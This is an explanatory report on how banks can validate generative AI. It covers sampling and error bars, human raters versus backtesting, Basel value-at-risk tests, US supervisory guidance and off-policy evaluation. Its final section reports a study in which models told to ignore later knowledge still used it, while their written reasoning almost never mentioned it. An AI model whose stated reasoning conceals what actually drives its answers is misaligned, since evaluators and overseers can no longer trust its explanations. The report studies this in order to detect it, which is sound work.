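# Validating generative AI: when human raters are needed, and how this differs from backtesting

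## What it means to validate a model

Validating a model means gathering evidence that it does its intended job well enough, and stating how far off that evidence could be. The practice is older than generative AI, which writes text or makes images rather than predicting a number or a category as older models did. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes testing and validation as a way to provide evidence that AI systems meet an organisation's goals while limiting harm. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and in the draft NIST asked for public comment on how to define those words.

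A bank might use one system to predict which borrowers will default and another to draft 10,000 replies a month to customer complaints. The second is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The bank wants to know the model's acceptance rate, which is the share of those drafts that a qualified complaints officer would accept.

A bank can test a model that predicts loan repayment by running it on old applications and comparing its predictions with what happened, which is known as backtesting. This is possible because the bank's records show within a year or two whether each borrower has kept up the payments. When a generative model drafts a letter to a customer, the bank has no comparable record of whether the letter was good. The customer may write again or give up, but neither response settles the question, so someone has to read the draft and judge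 it against the bank's standards.

### The parts of a statistical validation

Testing either system requires a defined quantity to estimate, a random sample of cases, a verdict on each case, and an estimate with a margin of error.

Evaluators often make mistakes when defining the quantity they want to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, built a statistical model of AI tests for NIST. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and it has a wider margin of error because the test questions are only a sample. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

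The bank faces the same choice. It can measure what share of October's 10,000 drafts were acceptable, which is an audit of work already done, or estimate what share of replies to complaints of this kind would be acceptable in general, which it needs to know before renewing the contract. It should also decide whether to assess single drafts or the best of several. Because a customer receives one letter, the bank should assess single drafts. In *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), the job site Indeed simulated a labelling task on which a model was right 70% of the time in a single run. It specified single-run accuracy as its target before comparing ways of calculating a margin of error, and traced some of the failures to methods that estimated a different quantity.

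A random sample gives every draft letter a known chance of selection, and in the simplest case the same chance. If a manager picks the letters, or the bank reads only those that provoked a second complaint, the sample will differ from the rest, and adding more letters chosen the same way won't correct that. Precision depends almost entirely on how many letters the officer reads rather than on their share of the total, so nobody has to read all 10,000.

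Suppose the bank draws 400 drafts at random and the officer accepts 340. Each verdict is the ground truth for its letter, meaning the answer that the test treats as correct. The estimate is 85%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI developer Anthropic, gives the formulas for the rest:

- The variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. For yes-or-no scores it is p(1 − p), here 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.
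- The standard error measures how much the estimate itself would typically vary from one random sample to the next. It is the square root of the variance divided by the sample size: √(0.1275/400), or about 1.8 percentage points.
- The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 81.5% to 88.5%. If the bank drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals it built this way would contain the true rate.

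With 100 letters the margin would be 7 points either way instead of 3.5. Halving the margin always costs four times the reading.

None of this arithmetic detects bias, which is error that pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. If the true acceptance rate is 80%, but the officer is in a hurry and passes a quarter of the letters that should fail, the pass rate rises by a quarter of 20%, or 5 points, and the expected result is again 85%. Reading more letters makes this wrong estimate look more precise. A sample of 10,000 drafts, collected over a year, would give an interval from 84.3% to 85.7%, which excludes the true rate. Any cheap grader carries the same risk, including an AI judge (a language model asked to do the grading), because scoring every letter the bank sends would not reduce the grader's bias.

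### A model that answers differently each time

Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same complaint, submitted twice, can produce one letter the officer would accept and one the officer would reject. This variation is large enough to distort comparisons between models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models' test results, notes that the scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models.

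Each complaint has some probability of getting an acceptable reply, perhaps 95% for a card that arrived late and 50% for a disputed inheritance, so the bank cannot sort complaints into those the system handles and those it does not. The system's quality is the average of those probabilities over all the complaints it receives. It is therefore an average over prompts (the inputs given to the model) and over repeated answers to each prompt.

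Miller writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered that question again and again, and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the overall estimate is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where Var(x) is the spread in difficulty between questions and E[σ²] is the average variance due to luck. Repeating answers shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example the questions range evenly from hopeless to certain, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, since asking the same questions again gives no information about the questions left out.

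That advice suits a laboratory with a fixed test and free computer grading. The bank has plenty of complaints, but its officer's time is expensive. With the figures in Miller's example, using 400 verdicts to grade one reply to each of 400 complaints gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while using them to grade four replies to each of 100 complaints gives 3.5. If the aim is to estimate the overall acceptance rate, the officer should grade one reply per complaint.

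Asking the same question several times is worthwhile when the bank wants to know how the system fails. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of test questions, one of word problems about simple tables and the other of logical arguments to mark valid or invalid. On the tables, though, the models were more consistent on any given question and varied more from one question to another. Two letter-writing systems could likewise both score 85%, one because it gets nearly every inheritance dispute wrong and the other because it gets about one letter in seven wrong whatever the subject. The bank could use the first system if it sent inheritance disputes to its staff, but it couldn't avoid the second system's errors by setting aside a particular subject.

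Repeated answers also make it easy to overstate precision. Four replies to one complaint are not independent evidence, and neither are fifty complaints about the same failed payment run. Statisticians use clustered standard errors to allow for cases that resemble one another. When Miller did so for an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that they are 40 to 60% too small in typical language-model evaluations.

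### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, attributes unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error.

Reliability alone is easy to achieve. The bank could write a short program that checks every draft for an apology, a case number and a date by which the customer will hear back. The program would always return the same verdict on the same letter, but it would also pass a polite letter that contains all three and refuses a refund the bank owes. Three experienced officers would probably disagree about some borderline drafts, yet their verdicts would reflect what the bank cares about much better. However, if one officer accepts a letter on Monday and rejects it on Thursday, the verdicts cannot be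 tracking quality very closely.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems under test, which can be calculated. Validity has no such formula, and the lab's *Validity*, from the same textbook, treats it as an argument that the evaluator builds from several kinds of evidence. For the bank, this might mean checking that the sample includes the rare and difficult complaints, that accepted letters lead to fewer appeals than rejected ones, and that the officers apply the standard the bank intended.

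People can disagree about that standard, since a lawyer may want a letter that admits nothing and a customer wants the money back. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, where people have to debate what a concept means as well as how to measure it. They want people with different stakes in the system to take part in that debate. The bank in this example has decided that a good letter is one that a qualified complaints officer would accept. It could instead have chosen to measure the share of customers who do not write again, or the share of letters that quote the correct balance. Each measure needs a different ground truth, and a computer can look up a balance without human judgement.

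### The claim that generative AI needs human raters

People disagree about how far generative AI can do without human opinions. On the podcast Moonshots (2025), Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of Invisible Technologies, argued for using human raters. Invisible sells human feedback to most of the large developers of language models and builds custom AI systems and tests for other companies, so it benefits if customers believe his argument. One of the podcast's hosts also disclosed on air that he advises the company.

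Fitzpatrick said that companies adopting generative AI struggle to find "a statistically validatable baseline to compare against". Banks have automated much of mortgage underwriting because they can backtest a credit decision. An investment memo is harder, since every firm has its own format and a memo might run to 10 pages or 40. Fitzpatrick also said that if most companies had to produce 10,000 reviews of insurance claims, they would not know how to tell whether the system worked. When a host asked whether automated AI researchers would soon make Invisible's marketplace of freelance experts unnecessary, Fitzpatrick answered that "you do need human feedback on almost every different sort of agent". An agent is a model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

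This is about as close as the industry comes to saying that raters are indispensable, but the word "almost" qualifies it. Fitzpatrick also makes an exception for contact centres, which already track time per call, cost per call and customer satisfaction. And the answer about agents mixed two uses of human feedback, training a model and testing it. A model might need a lot of human feedback to learn a task even if a program could then check the results.

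Other firms with something to sell are more guarded. Surge, whose raters compared models' answers on 1,276 tasks for Microsoft, calls automated benchmarks essential, though too narrow to show whether people like using a model. Label Studio, which makes data-labelling software, considers ground-truth sets for generative output "difficult if not impossible" to produce, yet recommends them wherever a task has a right answer. In Sacra's interview *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White, whose company recruits human participants, predicted that regulation will require more human validation. Even if it does, that would not settle the statistical question. These companies may well know more than most about how deployments fail, but their commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence from other sources.

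The claim that validating generative AI requires human raters is too vague to test as it stands. In its strong form, it says that no generative output can be validated without them. One counterexample would disprove that, such as a kind of output that a program or a later event can grade correctly.

The weak form of the claim is that when quality means what people would accept, the test must rely on some human judgement. To refute it, someone would have to estimate the bank's acceptance rate, with a reliable margin of error, without using human judgement at any stage. That looks very hard, partly because the weak form is nearly true by definition. If the test measures what complaints officers would accept, someone has to find out at some point what they accept.

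The definition leaves open how many verdicts the bank needs, how recent they must be, and whether machines can do most of the grading once people have supplied a few. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, by Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, describes a method of this last kind for banking and similar high-stakes fields. The method generates the tests and computes the scores automatically, and uses human judgement to calibrate the result.

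## How backtesting works, and where bank supervisors draw its limit

In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and the Federal Reserve jointly wrote guidance on models. *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2011) defines back-testing as comparing forecasts with actual outcomes over "a sample time period not used in model development". The period must also match the forecast, so a bank that predicts default within 12 months needs 12 months of repayment records to test the prediction.

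### A backtest step by step

For the bank's loan model, a backtest could run as follows:

1. The bank fits the model on loans it made in 2021 and 2022, then freezes it, so that nobody can adjust it once results start to come in.
2. It takes 10,000 loans from 2024 and gives the model only what the bank knew on the day each customer applied. A credit record downloaded today would give away payments the customer missed later.
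3. The model produces a probability of default within 12 months for each loan.
4. The bank looks up which borrowers defaulted. If it had started with this month's loans, it would have to wait a year.
5. It computes a loss, which in statistics means a penalty for wrong predictions and has nothing to do with money.
6. It compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand, and with the results of a rival model on the same loans.

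A common penalty is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. If the model gave a borrower a 2% chance of default, the penalty is 0.0004 if the borrower repaid and 0.96 if not. The average penalty, called the Brier score, means little by itself. If 4% of borrowers defaulted, predicting 4% for every borrower, with no information about individuals, would score 0.0384, so the model should score lower. It should also beat the model the bank already uses. The OCC recommended testing the old and new versions side by side whenever a bank adjusts a model, and warned that a new version that doesn't outperform the old one probably needs more changes or a complete redesign.

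The threshold is there because a model can rank borrowers in the right order and still predict too few defaults overall. If the 10,000 probabilities are correct and add up to 400 defaults, the actual number will usually fall between about 360 and 440, provided that borrowers default independently. If 520 borrowers default, the bank has to find out why. The model may leave out something important, or it may combine the right information in the wrong way. Bad luck is also possible, and more likely than that range suggests, because borrowers don't default independently. When a large employer closes, hundreds of them can miss payments in the same month.

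An easier test, called out-of-sample testing, is to set aside a random fifth of the 2021 and 2022 loans before fitting the model, then see how well it predicts those. This shows whether the model has found patterns that hold for other borrowers or has merely fitted the quirks of the loans it was built on. But the borrowers in the random fifth faced the same interest rates and job market as the rest. Out-of-time testing uses loans from a later period, so it also shows whether the patterns have lasted. If mortgage rates doubled in between, a model could do well on the random fifth and badly on the loans from 2024. The OCC considered samples set aside in this way an important part of building a model, but "not substitutes for back-testing".

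### Counting bad days: the value-at-risk test

Trading outcomes arrive much faster than lending outcomes, because a bank knows its trading profit or loss every evening. Value-at-risk is a forecast of how much a bank's trading positions could lose over a given period, here one day, at a stated confidence level. At 99% confidence, the loss should exceed the forecast on only one day in 100.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, lets banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses, provided the models pass a backtest. Under the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts its exceptions, the days in the past year on which its loss exceeded the forecast. A correct model should produce exceptions on 1% of days, or 2.5 on average in a year of about 250 trading days.

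A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, where the supervisor generally does nothing. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, which the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) called yellow, and ten or more put it in the red zone. To set the bank's capital requirement, the supervisor multiplies the model's figure by 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 at five exceptions and 2 in the red zone. A bank that goes from four exceptions to five needs about 13% more capital for the same positions. In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

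A correct model can have an unlucky year. The probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 independent days is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the true chance of an exception on any one day and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model p is 0.01. The formula gives 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% for five or more. Roughly one correct model in nine will leave the green zone in any given year through bad luck.

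Now take a model with 98% coverage, meaning that its forecast is large enough on only 98% of days. Exceptions happen twice as often as they should, or five times a year on average. With p at 0.02, the probabilities for zero to four exceptions add up to 43.9%, so this model leaves the green zone 56.1% of the time. A supervisor who relied on one year's count would miss the fault in 44 cases out of 100, which isn't much better than tossing a coin. Both results match those in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which also gives the probabilities for worse models:

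| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The chance that a model with five exceptions is correct depends on how many models were faulty to begin with, so the 10.8% does not measure it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 banks have correct models and the other 100 have models with 98% coverage. About 97 of the correct models and 56 of the faulty ones will leave the green zone, so nearly two thirds of the models that leave it are correct. This is why five exceptions lead to a moderate charge, and why the Committee wants supervisors to ask the bank for more information before they act.

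The faults that the count tends to miss can matter a good deal. If daily results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a correct forecast is nearly 25% larger than one with 97% coverage. The Committee found no single cut-off that would rarely reject a correct model and rarely accept a faulty one. More data would help. Over 1,000 days, the Committee's rule would start the amber zone at 15 exceptions, which a correct model would reach about 8% of the time and a model with 98% coverage about 90% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank may hold different positions and have replaced the model.

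The calculation also assumes that an exception on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. This is false in a market crisis. A model that reacts slowly to rising volatility can have the right number of exceptions over the long run and still produce five in two weeks, when the bank is least able to absorb the losses. The OCC therefore told banks to look for clusters of exceptions as well as count them.

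The Basel Committee admitted in 1996 that the test had limited power, but preferred it to "a purely judgmental standard". Even in the field best suited to backtesting, a year of undisputed outcomes leaves a lot of doubt about the model. A bank validating generative AI shouldn't expect firm conclusions from 250 verdicts on its letters either, if the failures it cares about are rare.

### What a backtest depends on

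A bank records its loss whether or not its value-at-risk forecast was good. Nobody has to judge the forecast to produce that figure, and the model's developer has no say in it.

People do have to decide in advance what counts as the outcome. Suppose the forecast is a loss of €10 million. The positions the bank held overnight fall by €12 million, but its traders make €4 million during the day, so the bank loses only €8 million. The Basel Committee requires banks to record both the hypothetical result, which assumes no trading during the day, and the actual result. Here the hypothetical loss counts as an exception because it exceeds the forecast, while the actual loss does not. At the end of the year the bank reports whichever record has more exceptions. Both records exclude fees, because steady fee income could hide a fault in the model. A day with a missing figure counts as an exception,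 so a bank can't avoid exceptions by losing data. The Committee had to use judgement to set these rules, but it did so once, before anyone knew the results, and nobody has to do so again for each forecast.

The outcome is also the same for every model under test. Share prices on a given day do not depend on which of three risk models the bank was running, so the bank can test all three, and any model built later, against the same loss. A verdict on one model's letter cannot be reused for a new model, because the new model will write a different letter.

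Careless reuse of test data can mislead the bank. Suppose its analysts try 20 useless changes to the loan model on the same 2024 loans, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one change looks good is 64%. If the analysts then pick the change that looks best, they have in effect fitted the model to the 2024 loans, and they need loans from 2025 to test it.

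Lending models are harder to backtest than trading models because a bank sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it makes. Suppose a bank received 14,000 applications in 2024 and approved 10,000. A new model would have approved 500 of the 4,000 that the bank rejected. Nobody knows whether those 500 applicants would have repaid, because they never got loans. The bank can compare the old and new models on the loans it made, but that comparison leaves out the 500. It could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, which would cost money, or check how rejected applicants fared with other lenders, who may have offered different terms. So even the standard example of a model that a bank can backtest lacks some of the outcomes needed to test it, and the more the new model differs from the old one, the more outcomes are missing.

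Outcomes can also come too late. A bank that forecasts defaults over ten years cannot wait ten years to find out whether its model works. The OCC still wanted banks to backtest such models eventually, but told them to track early warnings in the meantime, starting very soon after the model goes into use. For a mortgage, that might be the share of borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. An early warning is useful only to the extent that it predicts the long-term outcome, and the bank can't check that until some of the long-term outcomes are known.

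Past outcomes are also weak evidence about conditions that did not occur in the test period. A model tested on years of low unemployment might underestimate defaults in a recession. The OCC warned that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good times, and partly for this reason it told banks to keep checking models in use, at least once a year.

Validation still requires human judgement. The OCC wanted independent experts to examine a model's design and assumptions, and it described backtesting as only one part of the work. The experts do not have to supply the outcomes used in backtesting, but they do have to supply them for the bank's letters, unless the bank chooses a measure of quality that a program can compute or a later event can reveal.

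### The supervisors leave generative AI out

On 17 April 2026, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

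The agencies have kept much of the earlier approach to testing. They list out-of-sample and out-of-time testing among the ways to test a model during development. They also keep outcomes analysis, which includes backtesting, as a component of validation, and define it as work that "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes".

In a footnote, however, the agencies exclude generative AI and agents from the guidance, and the only reason they give is that the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". They do not claim that nobody can validate it, so SR 26-2 is not evidence for that claim. The bank's letter-writing system would have fit their definition of a model poorly anyway, because the definition covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and a letter is not an estimate. A bank still has to control tools outside the guidance, and the agencies leave it to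 the bank's own risk management to decide how.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, which accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" that would ask, among other things, how banks use generative AI and agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still called the request "planned" on 9 July. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

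Meanwhile, supervisors have started to ask about AI in every routine bank examination, including how banks govern it and whether they can switch it off, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026).

### Banks disagree about whether to validate it

Before the guidance changed, banks already differed on whether to validate language models by default. Of the 13 banks that the trade publication Risk.net asked, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs did so. The other 11, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the level of risk.

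According to the Risk.net comment piece *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, many banks avoided the requirement to validate models, most of them by classifying Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar products as productivity tools. The unnamed head of AI at a large global bank defended this approach by saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on which companies build many applications.

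Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, took the opposite position in a March 2026 paper in the *Journal of Operational Risk*. Sharma wants banks to classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them formally before use. Sharma accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. Sharma told Risk.net that the purpose is to bring risks such as hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true, into banks' existing process for finding and managing model weaknesses. Sharma bases the recommendation on tests with confidential results, so others cannot check how well the approach worked.

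The two sides are partly talking about different things. A foundation model can write poems, translate contracts and answer customers, and there is no obvious set of tasks from which to draw a random sample, so it's hard to say what one validation of the whole model would measure. The letter-writing system has one job and a known stream of complaints. The bank can define an acceptance rate for it, as it could for a human employee, without deciding how good the underlying model is at other tasks. On validating a single application, Sharma seems to have the better case, though the bank still has to find someone or something to grade the answers.

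Another objection is that generative models rarely give the same answer twice. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, also on Risk.net, says traditional validation assumes that a model gives a stable, repeatable output for given inputs. Validators also relied on a ground truth to test against. For generative AI, the missing ground truth is the more serious problem. If a bank had a correct verdict on every letter, random variation between letters would only add to the margin of error, which the bank could reduce by grading a larger sample. But even if the model wrote the same letter every time, the bank would still have no verdict on whether that letter was acceptable.

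Sharma does not expect validation to be enough, because it cannot be as exhaustive as it is for a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Sharma would also restrict staff to a library of approved prompts and have a person review the system's work, and considers this review the most important control against hallucination. The review protects the individual customer, but the bank can't use it to measure how often the system fails unless reviewers record their verdicts and the bank checks that they aren't approving letters without proper scrutiny.

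On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners and announced it in bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order from September, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had until then called artificial intelligence. The framework is meant mainly for generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

In the framework, the OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to the damage a system could do. A simple program that can make payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. For systems that could do more damage, the OCC suggests that a bank may need more independent validation and closer human oversight. By that reasoning, letters sent straight to customers would deserve more scrutiny than letters an officer reads first.

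The framework sets no requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes. According to this summary, examiners may still draw on some principles of model risk management, but a bank can adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to systems that change quickly and give varying answers. A US bank that drafts complaint letters with a language model can therefore expect its examiner to ask how it tests the letters, but supervisors have not prescribed an acceptance rate, a sample size or a method for judging which letters are good.

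## Why past data cannot grade a new generated answer

A bank can test a new loan-default model on its old loan records, but it can't use its verdicts on past letters to test a new letter-writing model, because the new model did not write those letters.

In prediction, each input x has an outcome y(x) that does not depend on the model, so the bank can grade any model m by comparing its output m(x) with y(x).

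In open-ended generation, x is a complaint and m(x) is a letter. The score s(x, m(x)) depends on both, and here it is 1 if the officer accepts the letter and 0 if not. The bank's records contain s(x, m_old(x)) for each complaint. The new model's acceptance rate is the average of s(x, m_new(x)), and the records contain such a score only where the new model repeats the old letter for that complaint word for word.

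Suppose the officer has rated the old model's replies to ten complaints, and the bank now runs a new model on the same ten:

| | Complaint | Old reply | Verdict | New reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card arrived late | Apologises, gives a date | Accepted | Word for word the same | Accepted |
| 2 | Charged twice | Refunds one charge | Accepted | Refunds it and adds $20 | ? |
| 3 | Disputed inheritance | Asks for the will | Rejected | Asks for a court document | ? |
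| 4 | Blocked payment | Explains the fraud check | Accepted | Explains it in half the length | ? |
| 5 | Wrong balance | Corrects it and apologises | Accepted | Corrects it, no apology | ? |
| 6 | Branch closure | Lists nearby branches | Accepted | Recommends the app | ? |
| 7 | Refund refused | Repeats the refusal | Rejected | Offers to review the case | ? |
| 8 | Lost cheque | Offers to cancel it | Accepted | Offers to cancel it for a fee | ? |
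| 9 | Overdraft fee | Waives the fee | Accepted | Waives half the fee | ? |
| 10 | Rude staff | Denies the incident | Rejected | Apologises for it | ? |

The officer accepted seven of the old replies. The bank has a verdict on only one of the new model's ten replies, an acceptance, so the new model's acceptance rate on these complaints could be anything from 10% to 100%. If you suspect that reply 7 is better than the old one and reply 9 is worse, you are making a new judgement that the bank's records don't contain.

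The old verdicts are still useful to some extent because they show which complaints the old model answered badly, and a similar model may well fail on the same ones. But the bank can't tell how much the two models' failures overlap without verdicts on some of the new letters.

This problem affects nearly every letter, but it is milder in lending, where it affects cases such as the 500 applicants whom only the new loan model would have approved.

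Replaying old complaints does not help with the grading. The bank could run all of last year's complaints through the new model overnight and get 120,000 new letters, but none of them would be graded. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that this is an unusual position for statisticians. The standard methods for judging an untried system from old records assume that nobody can run the new system, as with a medical treatment too risky to try. A language model is cheap to run, but having experts grade its writing is expensive.

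### Reweighting old ratings

Those standard methods are called off-policy evaluation. A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do, and the evaluation is "off-policy" because the data come from a different policy than the one being tested. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* and asked whether a new model always needs new human feedback.

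The simplest version is called importance weighting. Each old verdict gets a weight

w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

where π(a | x) is the probability that a model writes answer a to input x. The estimate is the average of w × s over the old answers. An answer that the new model is twice as likely to write counts double, and one it would almost never write counts for almost nothing.

Suppose the system only chooses between two standard letters, a refund and an apology. The old model picks each half the time, and the officer accepts 90% of the refund letters and 60% of the apologies. The new model picks the refund 80% of the time. Refund verdicts get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and apology verdicts get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated acceptance rate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. This is exactly the new model's acceptance rate, and the officer did not have to read any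 new letters.

Bhargava and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased, so its errors average out over many repetitions. They also warn that the estimate can vary widely when the two models are not close. Each query in their synthetic tests had only seven possible responses, whereas a complaint has a practically unlimited number of possible replies.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight for a whole letter is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose a letter has 500 tokens, and the logarithm of the ratio at each token has a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between the models is then modest: the new model's probability for each token is typically about 20% higher or lower than the old model's. If the ratios are independent, the logarithm of the letter's weight has a mean of 500 × −0.02 = −10 and a variance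 of 500 × 0.2² = 20.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted verdicts that would be as informative as the weighted ones. When the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution with these figures, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is e²⁰. It therefore takes about e²⁰ old verdicts, or 485 million, to match a single verdict on a letter from the new model. At 10,000 letters a month, the bank would need about 4,000 years to write that many letters.

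The typical letter in this example has a weight of about 1/22,000. On average, about four letters in a million carry half of the total weight. A sample of 400 will almost certainly contain none of those, so the estimate will usually be far too low. The estimator is unbiased, but this helps little with a single sample, because the low estimates are offset only by enormous ones from very rare samples. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, the variance grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

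Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but a few letters still dominate it. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that this version can also require a sample that grows exponentially with length.

With the same difference per token, shorter answers do much better:

| Length of answer | Variance of log weight | Old verdicts worth one new verdict | What 400 old verdicts are worth |
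|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.2 | 1.2 | 327 |
| 50 tokens | 2 | 7.4 | 54 |
| 100 tokens | 4 | 55 | 7 |
| 500 tokens | 20 | 485 million | less than one |

Making the models more similar has the same effect as shortening the answers. If the standard deviation per token were 0.02 instead of 0.2, with the mean scaled to match, a 500-token letter would do as well as the 5-token answer.

Tests on real models roughly match this arithmetic. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and had five systems answer all of them. They then tried to evaluate four of the systems using grades of the fifth system's answers. When only the system prompt changed (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the effective sample size fell to 0.6% of the total, or about 30 answers. The true figure is probably lower,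 because a sample that misses the rare answers with huge weights understates how unequal the weights are. GPT-5, not people, graded the answers, but the weights don't depend on who does the grading.

They next smoothed the weights, which made them more equal and raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Smoothing added no grades for the kinds of answer the old system rarely wrote. In a simulation with exact probabilities, the share of old answers that fell in the new model's typical range dropped from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, except when the two models were very similar.

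Landesberg and Narayan conclude that reweighting may still work for short outputs, near-identical models and choices among a few tools. But it can fail even for near-identical models. One of their systems, a copy of the original with a different random seed, had an effective sample size of 26% instead of the expected 100%, apparently because the probabilities they obtained for each answer were unreliable. Many commercial models don't disclose these probabilities.

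Past data is more useful when a system chooses from a short list. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coaching system's choice of tool and style at each turn, not the wording of its replies. Users rated 80% of the turns, and at most 0.29% of the weights had to be capped at 50. The bank could do the same if its system chose among a dozen approved letters and the old system had sometimes picked each letter for similar complaints.

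Another approach compares answers by meaning instead of exact wording. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts with old answers that people have rated and new answers that nobody has rated. Small AI judges score both sets, and the human ratings show how far the judges were wrong on each old answer. The method averages these errors, giving more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones in meaning, and uses the result to correct the judges' average score for the new answers.

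Xiang and colleagues tested this on human preference data by estimating how often people preferred a model's answer to a rival's. Estimates from importance weighting were off by 26 to 41 percentage points, while those from the new method were off by 1 to 10. In a further test, using only the judges or only the reweighted human ratings gave errors of at least about 24 points, so the gain came from combining them.

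This is an improvement, but the AI judges still had to give verdicts on the new answers. The correction also assumes that judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. Such a method may treat a letter that refunds $50 and one that refunds $500 as nearly the same, though the officer would accept only one of them. Without that assumption, 100 human verdicts on the new model's own answers would estimate a rate near 50% with a typical error of about 4 points.

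### When the training text contains the outcome

The argument so far does not apply to some generated answers, because a fact about the input determines whether they are right. For example, if a language model forecasts whether a central bank will raise interest rates in March, the bank's decision shows whether that forecast, and every other model's, was right, so such forecasts seem ideal for backtesting.

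A fair backtest gives the model only what people knew on the date of the forecast. But if the event happened before a language model's training cutoff, the text it learned from may include the outcome. Researchers call this leakage, or look-ahead bias.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned later does not work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, some settled before all the models' cutoffs and some after. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length than for the others. Yet their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

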